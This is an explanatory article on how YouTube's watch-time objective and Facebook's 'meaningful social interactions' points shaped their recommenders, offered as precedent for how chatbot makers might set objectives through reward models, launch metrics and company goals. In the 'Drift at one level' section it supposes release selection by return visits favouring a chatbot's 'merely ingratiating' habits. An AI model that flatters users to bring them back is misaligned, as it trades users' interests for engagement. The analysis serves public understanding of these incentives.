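# Engagement Metrics at YouTube and Facebook as a Precedent for the Objectives of Conversational AI

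## Engagement objectives and how companies set them

Technology companies use "engagement" to mean measured use of a product, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments, messages sent and return visits. An engagement objective is a measure of this kind that a company tries to raise, either by building it into its software or by setting it as a target for staff. The best-documented examples come from YouTube, Google's video service, and Facebook, the social network owned by Meta. In 2012 YouTube began to favour the videos that added most to the time people spent watching. In 2018 Facebook began to rank its main feed by a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Both services are free to use and earn most of their revenue from advertising.

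Companies that make chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now have much the same information about their users as YouTube and Facebook do. They collect ratings of answers and count returning users, and OpenAI has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. It is unclear how far the history of YouTube and Facebook predicts what companies will build chatbots to do, partly because a company has several objectives at once, in different places, and these may conflict.

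### How a recommender ranks

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, out of a stock far too large to browse, each user will see. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a design that many services share. Once the service has removed material that breaks its rules, a fast and fairly crude filter picks out candidates for the user, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. Machine-learned models then predict how likely this user is to click on each candidate, like it, comment on it or share it. Finally the system combines those predictions into one number, the ranking score, and sorts by it, often with a last adjustment so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen. The core of the score is a weighted sum:

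score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The models estimate the probabilities from how similar people responded to similar items in the past, and staff set the weights. When an action is measured by amount, a predicted amount can replace the probability, as in YouTube's prediction of minutes watched.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A quarrelsome political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it ranks first. If the weight of a comment is cut to 3, the photograph leads by 0.23 to 0.17, though the predictions are the same.

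Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives a practical reason for ranking posts by engagement. A company may care about revenue, or about satisfied users who stay for years, but neither goal determines which post the software should show one person at one moment. The company can, however, immediately record whether the user clicked or commented on each post.

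In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first large social network to publish the weights in its engagement formula. It left them out of the code it released because staff change them too often, as Narayanan explains in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan saw no sign in the formula of dwell time, the time a reader spends on a post without acting on it, and approved of leaving it out because people linger over many things they would never share. The advertising trade site PPC Land (2026) reported that X released new code in January 2026. Third-party documentation of that code on Mintlify, a site for software manuals, gives the same weighted sum, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports, but also lists a prediction of dwelling. On this evidence, X kept the weighted sum between the two releases but changed what it counts as engagement.

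In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They found that a full ranking formula often adds hundreds of terms and adjustments to the core formula. They also write that most platforms give substantial weight to scores for an item's quality, which lowers engagement at least in the short run.

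### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot writes its answer instead of picking one from an existing set, so it has no list of weights of this kind. It runs on a large language model, a program that engineers first train to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They then shape its behavior in further stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail for the AI characters that people can chat with on Meta's apps, and the general outline is typical.

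Engineers begin with examples of good answers, which they train the model to imitate. Next, people compare two answers to the same message and mark the better. From many such comparisons the engineers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number, by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

where x is the conversation so far, r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores both answers alike, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer two points ahead, σ gives about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model does the job that predictions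 and weights do in a recommender, with the difference that nobody can open it and read off how much a compliment is worth.

Engineers can use feedback from users at several stages. They can send comparers conversations from live traffic. They can train extra models to predict whether a user will press "thumbs up" or send another message, and add those predictions to the reward, as OpenAI did with ratings from ChatGPT's users in 2025. They can also use the predictions to choose answers for the model to imitate. Finally, they can test finished versions on the public and keep the one people use most. Nie and colleagues experimented with signals from users but found them noisy, so they made paid comparers' judgements the main part of the reward and in the end used the signals only to select training examples. Engagement still entered the training, because the instructions asked comparers to rank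 answers by how engaging they were.

### Launch metrics, company goals and pay

Before a company releases a change, it usually runs an A/B test, in which it splits users at random between the existing version and the changed one and compares what the two groups do. The company decides the result by a measure called the launch metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls this measure the overall evaluation criterion and reports that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Selecting changes by a launch metric therefore rules out much of what engineers propose, and over the years it determines much of what a product becomes.

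*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who estimate that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. Typical tests last between three days and three months, but the companies' goals run over quarters and years. The standard problem is therefore to predict, from seven days of clicks, comments and return visits, how many people will use the service daily in six months. Sigerson and colleagues add that chatbot makers may face the same problem when they change a model or its standing instructions.

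Companies also set goals above the launch metric, both for teams and for the company as a whole. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a team's goal usually covers the combined effect of its changes over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group of users who received none of them, while the top-line goals are figures such as daily users and revenue.

Companies can pass these goals on to individual staff through pay, but accounts of how Facebook did so conflict. Executive bonuses in 2017 depended partly on growth in users and revenue, according to Quartz's *Facebook will start measuring “social” good in its employee performance reviews*. *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reported that in February 2019 the company added progress on problems such as misinformation and hate speech to the bonus criteria for its nearly 36,000 employees.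 In written answers to the Senate, Facebook (2021) called its process "holistic" and said that it did not depend on any single metric. Later that year Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked internal documents, told senators that bonuses still depended on the meaningful social interactions (MSI) system, according to Good Morning America. Fortune (2026) reported that Arturo Béjar, who worked on user safety at the company until 2015 and again from 2019 to 2021, testified in August 2026 that reviews and pay for people on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. Béjar was a witness for the plaintiffs, and Facebook was defending itself when it wrote to the Senate. The company's answer did list engagement among the goals of its product staff, so the dispute is about how heavily it counted.

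For the most senior people, the link is through the share price. Meta's 2026 pay plan for several top executives depends heavily on it, according to *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

### Why revenue follows use

About 98% of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, by the figure in Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a filing in a shareholder campaign. A simple product shows why use matters so much to such a business:

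advertising revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per unit of time × price per advertisement

If the number of advertisements per hour and the price of each stay the same, 10% more time on the platform brings in 10% more advertising revenue. The company can also show more advertisements per hour, but users gradually react to that. Sigerson and colleagues cite a long trial at Pandora, a music-streaming service, where the effects of a changed advertising load could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Session length and return visits measure the attention that companies can sell to advertisers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's view, this is why feeds put advertisers ahead of users.

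Stray and colleagues note that in many settings better-chosen content does not translate directly into revenue, and that services often use a separate recommender, with its own objective, to choose advertisements. Subscription businesses also need people to return, but a subscriber who stays twice as long pays the same fee, while advertising brings in money for each additional minute.

### Drift at one level

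The formula or reward, the launch metric and the company goal can each change independently. The 2019 bonus criteria changed a company-level goal without changing any weights in the feed. X added dwell time to its formula without needing a new company goal.

Changes in the launch metric are the hardest to see from outside. A company could train its chatbot only on experts' judgements of accuracy and never alter the reward model. But if it chose each release from five candidates the experts found acceptable, and always shipped the one that brought most users back within a week, it would be selecting for return visits. Over ten releases, this can favour any habit of the model that brings people back, whether useful or merely ingratiating. The company could still truthfully say that it does not train for engagement. Such a denial, or an accusation that a company does optimise for engagement,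 means little unless it is clear which of the three levels it concerns.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, as minutes watched may stand in for satisfaction. Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics are proxies, and that even a good one changes its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it. In their example, teachers teach to the test when the results decide which students move up a year. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

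The mechanism is easiest to follow in the model that *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses for recommenders. For a single kind of behaviour, it writes the predicted engagement with an item as

y = v + b + ξ + e

Here v is the item's true value, meaning what the user would think of it on reflection, and b is a bias towards engaging with it regardless of value. The term ξ is noise in the prediction, and e is the effort its producer puts into provoking the behaviour. Of two items, the worse one ranks first whenever its advantage in b + ξ + e is bigger than its shortfall in v. Ranking by y works well if items differ a lot in value and little in the other terms, but it works less well under stronger optimisation. The highest score among a thousand candidates is more likely than the highest of three to come from an extreme bias or a lucky error, and producers who notice what ranks first will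 raise e. Chatbot training has a similar problem, because reinforcement learning searches a huge space of possible answers for those the reward model overrates. To guard against this, Nie and colleagues also judged candidate versions with a second reward model of a different design.

A bug in a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results, and Kohavi and colleagues found that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on advertisements because these now looked better than the results beside them. Share of all queries and revenue per search were both top-level company goals. Kohavi and colleagues broke monthly queries down into users × sessions per user × queries per session. They argued that a good engine should lower queries per session as long as people complete their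 tasks, and they made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion for judging tests.

How common such failures are depends on what the proxy is meant to measure. Short tests predict a company's own long-run figures well. Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, and a review of 200 Netflix tests found that the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision in 95% of cases. The exceptions mostly involve content quality, aggressive charging and pricing. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group.

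These comparisons do not show whether a person who comes back every day for a year is better off for it, because their long-run figure is itself a measure of use or revenue. An ordinary A/B test also cannot detect harm that falls on everyone. Narayanan points out that such tests assume each user's behaviour is independent of the others', and that damage to an election, for example, would affect both the treated group and the comparison group.

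### Commercial drift and the honest mistake

Critics of engagement objectives often conflate two accusations. The first is commercial drift, in which a company changes a system's objective towards what raises use or revenue and away from its stated purpose. The second is that the company in good faith chose a proxy that turned out to be bad. Showing drift takes evidence that the objective changed and why, such as a revised launch metric and a memo giving the reasons for it. A proxy can be shown to be bad without evidence of motive, if the measure rose while what it was meant to track did not.

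Motives are often mixed, which makes the first accusation hard to prove. YouTube explained its change to creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, saying that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and, in the same paragraph, that it gave YouTube's partners more chances to earn revenue. If the first reason was sincere, the second does not turn the decision into drift.

A company may also learn that its proxy is bad and keep it because it would lose users by switching to a better one. Strictly, this is not drift, because the objective has not changed. But the company can no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and the relevant evidence is what it knew, which tests it learned this from, and what it did next.

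## YouTube: from views to watch time

YouTube at first recommended whatever was popular. In 2008, it ranked videos by views on a single "Trending" page, Cristos Goodrow recalled in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. Few people watched the videos on that page, and most viewing began with a search or a link on another site. Goodrow, an engineer, joined in 2011 to run search and discovery, the part of YouTube that decides what people see next. The features he inherited were designed to increase views, each of which began with a click.

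People click on a title and thumbnail before they have seen the video. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on one promising video after another and finds only other fans talking about the match. Measured by views, each click counted as a success. When YouTube explained the problem to creators, it gave "cleavage thumbnails" as another example.

### The switch of 2012

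In September 2011 Goodrow wrote to YouTube's leaders that, other things being equal, the goal was to increase watch time. John Doerr, an investor who sat on Google's board, describes this in his 2018 book *Measure What Matters*, which the essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* summarises. Goodrow reasoned that people who watched for longer were more satisfied, and that a satisfied audience would bring in more advertising and more creators. Doerr calls this "a virtuous cycle". Goodrow took six months to win the argument. In March 2012 YouTube released a recommender designed to raise watch time, which built on work by Jim McFadden, another Google engineer.

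Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*, reported that clicks fell by nearly 20%, partly because people stayed longer with each video. Some executives and video makers objected. The new recommender was a failure by the old measure, but YouTube kept it because total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising.

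YouTube told creators that the new target favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including later views. A four-minute song that leads to an hour of music could therefore do better than a ten-minute talk after which the viewer leaves. Creators had already begun to change the length of their videos to suit what they thought the system favoured. Some shortened them so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire.

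### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That was about a fifth of the time people spend watching television, The Information reported. In Doerr's account, Shishir Mehrotra, who led YouTube's technical side, announced the goal at the annual leadership meeting and described it as a tenfold increase. Tenfold growth in four years requires an increase of about 78% a year. Optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million hours by the deadline, the Journal reported.

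YouTube managed the goal through "objectives and key results", a system Google uses to pair a broad objective with a few measurable results. The billion-hour goal had separate key results for the search team and main app, for viewing on televisions, for gaming and for virtual reality. According to The Information, employees learned that the target would matter more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. Doerr also said on a podcast from ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that the goal was hours, "not revenues, not ads".

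Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in February 2014, when YouTube was about a third of the way to its goal of a billion hours. She later recalled, in remarks quoted by MediaPost, that some people thought the goal "would break the internet", and that she had supported it because a clear and measurable objective would energise staff. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. Goodrow announced this the following year in *You know what's cool?*, where he wrote that watch time had seemed a better guide than views to whether a viewer really enjoyed a video, and that choosing it "wasn't an easy call".

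Recommendations accounted for 700 million of the billion hours, according to WBUR (2019), a Boston radio station. A change in how the software ranked videos could therefore affect most of what people watched on YouTube.

### How the ranking model counted minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), published by three Google engineers four years after the switch, describes how YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time. One neural network picked candidate videos and another ranked them. An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one person, and click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Ranking by click-through rate often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. The final score was therefore "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression" (quoted in Tubefilter's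 *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm*, 2017), and the engineers kept tuning it based on live A/B tests.

To predict watch time, Covington and colleagues adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Logistic regression estimates odds, in this case the number of impressions that led to a click divided by the number that did not. The engineers changed the weights. An impression without a click still counted once, but a clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the viewer then spent watching. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out why this works. If N impressions produce k clicks, and Tᵢ is the watch time after click i, the model learns

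odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

odds = E(T) / (1 − p)

E(T) is the average watch time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero, and p is the click-through rate, k/N. On YouTube p is around 1%, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A has the better thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but its viewers leave after a minute. Video B gets 40 clicks, and its viewers stay for six minutes.

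| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Click-through rate | 10% | 4% |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 6 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 240 |
| Expected watch time per impression | 0.10 minutes | 0.24 minutes |
| Learned odds | 100 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.11 | 240 ÷ 960 = 0.25 |

A gets 100 clicks to B's 40, but B's odds are more than twice A's, so a system that ranks by watch time puts B first. The odds approximate expected watch time less closely here than on the real service, because both click-through rates are well above 1%. They overstate A's expected watch time by 11% and B's by 4%. This error favours the video with more clicks and can change the ranking when two videos are close. If B's 40 viewers had watched a total of only 105 minutes, B would still have had the higher expected watch time (0.105 against 0.100), but A would have had the higher odds (0.111 against 0.109).

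The real system uses a network that learns from many past impressions, rather than a tally like this for each video. The network estimates the odds for a given viewer and video, even if the viewer has never come across that video.

Ranking by watch time has its own bias, towards longer videos. If 100 people watch a two-minute clip to the end, they generate 200 minutes of watch time. If another 100 click on a half-hour video and give up after three minutes, they generate 300. With equal impressions, the system would rank the half-hour video above the clip, even though all its viewers gave up early. YouTube had warned creators that longer videos would not necessarily earn more watch time, because it is harder to hold people's attention for longer. That is true, but the half-hour video in this example earns more even though its viewers watched only a tenth of it.

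### Surveys and the ranker of 2019

Goodrow acknowledged that watch time also did not distinguish time people valued from time they regretted. He wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because most people never fill in a survey, engineers trained a model to predict each viewer's answers, and held back some real answers to check the predictions.

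Counting valued minutes can reverse a ranking. In the example above, suppose viewers who gave four or five stars accounted for 90% of the minutes watched on video A but only a third of those on video B. A would then have 90 valued minutes and B 80, so A would lead again, this time because its viewers liked it.

A company spokeswoman dated the recommender's "focus on satisfaction" to 2016, the year YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) described a ranker for the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one now playing. The ranker predicts engagement actions, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction actions, such as likes, ratings and dismissals, which are clicks that tell YouTube to remove a suggestion. It multiplies the weighted predictions to get one score, where the usual formula adds them, so one very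 low prediction can give a video a low score even if its other predictions are high. Engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on engagement and satisfaction together.

Zhao and colleagues at Google called the mismatch between what users do and what is useful to them a critical issue in industrial ranking systems. Asking people directly would be better, but it is too expensive to do at scale. The team also described a feedback loop. People often click on a video because it is at the top of the list, and a model trained on those clicks learns to put it there again. To correct for this, the engineers added a small network that estimates how much of each click is due to position, so that the main model can learn the rest.

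YouTube was also changing its internal targets. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that it had introduced two new metrics in two years. One measured all the time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. Their anonymous sources said the two metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators. But YouTube had not settled how to define quality, and it declined to say whether it had stopped using watch time.

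Viewer feedback was a poor basis for that definition. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, pointed Bergen and Shaw to a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, where likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to 1 on the five latest videos. People who seek out such a channel are satisfied with it, so a satisfaction score favours it. Goodrow accepted the general point in 2021, writing that someone may report being very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still would not want to recommend it.

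### Warnings from staff and "borderline" videos

YouTube addressed such videos in January 2019, when it began to recommend less borderline content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Typical examples are conspiracy theories and false medical claims. Outside evaluators rate videos against published guidelines, and YouTube uses their ratings to train software that classifies videos across the whole service. YouTube recommends a video less if the software classes it as borderline, whatever its expected watch time.

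Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that a privacy engineer at Google had suggested to YouTube's policy chief that the service stop recommending videos "close to the line" of its takedown policy. YouTube rejected the proposal. According to The Verge Today, a former engineer dated the rejection to 2016, the last year of the billion-hour goal. YouTube's policy of January 2019 was similar to the privacy engineer's original suggestion. Bloomberg also reported that, at a meeting after the 2016 presidential election, an employee worried that extreme publishers dominated YouTube's most popular election videos. YouTube did not immediately change its policy.

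Bloomberg concluded that Wojcicki and other executives had been unable or unwilling to act because they were too focused on viewing time. This conclusion rests largely on the recollections of current and former staff, many of them anonymous. YouTube disputed it, saying that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform", as quoted in Gizmodo's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*. But Bloomberg reported that in early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos, then the term for a loose far-right movement, into an experimental category. The category ranked among the most popular on YouTube by internal engagement data, alongside music, sports and gaming.

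Both accounts may be accurate, since they use different measures. In his later defence, Goodrow wrote that videos claiming the Earth is flat far outnumber those claiming it is round, but get far fewer views on average. The employee compared category totals, and a category's total can be high if a few people watch a great deal of it. "Alt-right" and "borderline" also don't refer to the same set of videos.

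The results of the 2019 change suggest that YouTube could have made it sooner with little loss of revenue or watch time. Goodrow reported that the change cut by 70% the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. By 2021, he said, recommendations of borderline videos accounted for well under 1% of viewing. If the American figure held elsewhere, the share before the change was probably no more than about 3%. That would be at most about 30 million of the billion hours watched each day, a large audience for false medical advice but a small part of YouTube's business. These videos also earned less than others because advertisers often refused to appear beside them. An earlier demotion of tabloid material had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

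These figures are YouTube's own and count only videos its classifiers recognise as borderline. If they are right, greed is a weak explanation for the 2016 refusal, because the company had little to lose. The evidence better fits the explanation that YouTube judged most decisions by hours watched, a measure that would not have reflected the benefit of removing the videos from recommendations.

### What outside researchers found

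In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube recommended ever more extreme videos because they kept people watching. During the 2016 campaign she had watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, and YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white-supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. The idea became known as the "rabbit hole", and researchers have since tested it in several ways.

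*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) summarises research on how people reach extremist content on YouTube. A large audit in 2020 showed that the site's recommendations could lead users towards such content. A 2021 study of many real people's browsing records found that most viewers of extreme videos had gone straight to them or followed links from other websites. In 2023, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues similarly found in their data that subscriptions and outside links did more than the algorithm to bring people to extremist channels.

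The audit records what the recommender offers and the browsing studies record what people open, so both can be right if few people follow the recommendations. The browsing studies are therefore strong evidence against the claim that YouTube radicalised ordinary viewers in large numbers, but weaker evidence against the claim that it gave people who already held extreme views more videos that shared those views. A viewer who subscribes to an extremist channel may have found it through a recommendation months earlier, and a study of how people reached each video would count the later views as coming from the subscription.

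A recommender's influence is hard to separate from a viewer's own taste. For a study published in 2024, researchers built "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first copy a real person's viewing and then follow the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the bot's viewing and the person's is an estimate of the recommender's effect. Bots that followed recommendations alone watched less partisan material, on average, than the people they had copied. Partly because fake accounts represent real people poorly, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* instead uses behavioural data from participants whose leanings became more extreme. Focusing on these participants could reveal a strong effect on a small group, which an average over all users can hide.

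Timing limits what this research can reveal about the watch-time years. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that recent papers had found that recommendations were not steering viewers towards extreme content. But studies of viewing after January 2019 cover a recommender that YouTube had already changed to prevent such steering. Nobody outside the company could run A/B tests on the system of 2012 to 2018, and YouTube has not published its own results on radicalisation from that time.

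### Viewer value and advertising

YouTube said publicly that it made the switch because watch time served viewers better than clicks. Misleading thumbnails were a real problem, and the company accepted a fall in views to get rid of them. The switch also suited YouTube's advertising business. According to TechNewsWorld, the Bloomberg reporter Mark Bergen wrote that Kamangar and Robert Kyncl, who had come from Netflix, had the task of making YouTube profitable. In 2012 the company "concluded that the more people watched, the more ads it could run".

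Both motives led to the same decision, so the decision does not show which mattered more. Neither does the order to put hours ahead of revenue, because a company may give up income now to build an audience it can sell later. Cases in which more minutes would plainly hurt the viewer are more informative. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology firms, published several in *YouTube* (2026), a selection of exhibits from the federal lawsuits against social media companies.

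An internal strategy paper from 2018 estimated that about 10% of people aged 13 to 24 on YouTube, or 32 million, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. It also estimated that about 7% of teenagers watched past midnight on school nights, and noted that teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems. The 88% figure is a correlation, as troubled teenagers may stay up late to watch videos, and late viewing may also worsen their problems.

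In a 2019 planning document, YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve wellbeing. In 2021 an employee explained that a feature to help people stop watching and go to sleep had not gone ahead because it "just wasn't as high a ROI" (return on investment) as other projects. In a 2024 draft, staff acknowledged that YouTube had fallen behind most popular social media platforms in setting time limits within the app. Tech Oversight chose these passages to make a case, and a Google spokesperson has called the excerpts in the litigation "cherry-picked". YouTube did introduce viewing timers and reminders to take a break. Even so, the documents show that employees knew of a harm that came with long viewing, and that features to help those viewers had to compete with other projects on expected return.

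Goodrow testified about the metric on 23 February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial that ended in a verdict against both Meta and YouTube. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told the jury, according to an AFP report published by The Star as *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. "It's designed to give people the most value." He argued that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure because it means the software has not found what the person wanted. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority and pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. Goodrow also testified that his own children watched for five or six hours a day and that this was "very good" for them, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6*.

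His denial is easier to accept for 2026 than for the period Lanier was asking about. Today's recommender takes surveys, likes and dismissals into account and demotes some videos regardless of how long people would watch them. Between 2012 and 2016, however, the company's main goal was a target for total watch time, and its published ranking model scored videos mainly by expected watch time. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, reported that Goodrow, who had proposed the metric, defended it as a measure of value to users, as he had in 2011. But a company that treats watch time as a measure of value will maximise watch time when it tries to increase value.

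### The "viewer addiction" email

A damaging remark that came out of the litigation has little to do with ranking. In June 2012 a YouTube employee, Jason Toff, circulated product review notes that included the sentence "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". Newswav reported that lawyers asked John Harding, a YouTube vice president, about it in a 2025 deposition. He answered that the document was about an app for making videos, so the line "doesn't even make sense", because the app was for creators, not viewers. He was not sure whether YouTube had ever released the app.

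*Notes from iOS Creator App review* (Thiel and Toff, 2012) supports his account of what the meeting was about. The notes cover shaky footage, colour correction, scene breaks and whether people prefer to hold a phone upright. The line about addiction appears under the heading for the app's value to users, directly after a remark that two rival video apps, Socialcam and Viddy, "should not be the model" for it. Toff did not record who said the line, or whether it described YouTube's app or criticised the rivals. His colleague Paul Thiel replied the next morning that the notes were "awesome" and worried only that the first version would have too many features.

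Harding's account does not fully explain away the phrase "viewer addiction." Creators make videos for viewers, and someone in a meeting of ten people found it natural to describe a product's goal that way. Mehrotra, who announced the billion-hour target a few months later, was at the meeting. Still, the notes contain no instruction to change a ranking formula, a launch metric or a company goal. The billion-hour target and the model that Covington and colleagues described are far better evidence of what YouTube built its recommender to do.

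## Facebook: ranking by "meaningful social interactions"

YouTube adopted watch time because clicks were a poor guide to whether people liked a video. Facebook later moved the other way, from time towards actions. On 11 January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour what friends and family share over posts from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He also gave product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show each user relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between users and the people close to them. Staff measured progress with a points system called meaningful social interactions (MSI).

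Most of the public evidence about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Hagey and Horwitz first reported on them in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and a group of 17 news organisations later worked from redacted copies. Many of the documents are notes that employees posted for one another, so they mix decisions with proposals and complaints. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on problems such as misinformation and abuse, argued that this "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread.

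### The public reason and the internal one

Facebook publicly justified the ranking change as good for users' well-being. *Hard Questions* (2017), a company post from the month before, linked people's health and happiness to the strength of their relationships. Zuckerberg argued in January that talking with other people was good for users, while passively watching videos or reading articles might not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the remaining time would be more valuable.

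Time spent on Facebook was already falling after the company cut back on viral videos in 2017. Zuckerberg told investors that its changes had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or two minutes for each of 1.4 billion daily users, according to *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*. Fortune (2018) put the drop at roughly 5%. If 50 million hours was 5% of the total, people were spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, as much as YouTube had reached in October 2016. In the last quarter of 2017, the number of daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time.

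Facebook was giving up some of the time users spent on it, but not necessarily income. According to the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2018), Zuckerberg said that time people spent interacting in the News Feed was more profitable than time they spent passively consuming video or news.

Hagey and Horwitz found that staff inside Facebook were worried about a different decline, in comments, likes and reshares, which had fallen through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the text and photographs that people share with all their friends, had been declining for years despite attempts to stop it. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they concluded that video and other professional material was probably part of the cause. In a training video, an employee spoke of an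 "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

If passive viewing made people unhappy and also made them post less, more conversation would help both the users and the company, as long as it was friendly. A hostile comment also raises the count of interactions, but it doesn't improve anyone's well-being.

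### Setting the points

Facebook's staff had little time to deal with that difficulty. The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and by 21 December had a first version ready for release in early 2018. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the team chose the weights in just over a month.

The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The team also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each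 kind of feedback. The scale therefore partly reflected how much an interaction encouraged people to post again, which Facebook's users were doing less.

Metz gives these points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for event invitations, where they give 5 points for a reply and 30 for an RSVP.

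Suppose a holiday photograph gets 100 likes. It scores 100. A post about a local political quarrel gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 4 long comments:

(20 × 1) + (10 × 5) + (4 × 30) = 20 + 50 + 120 = 190

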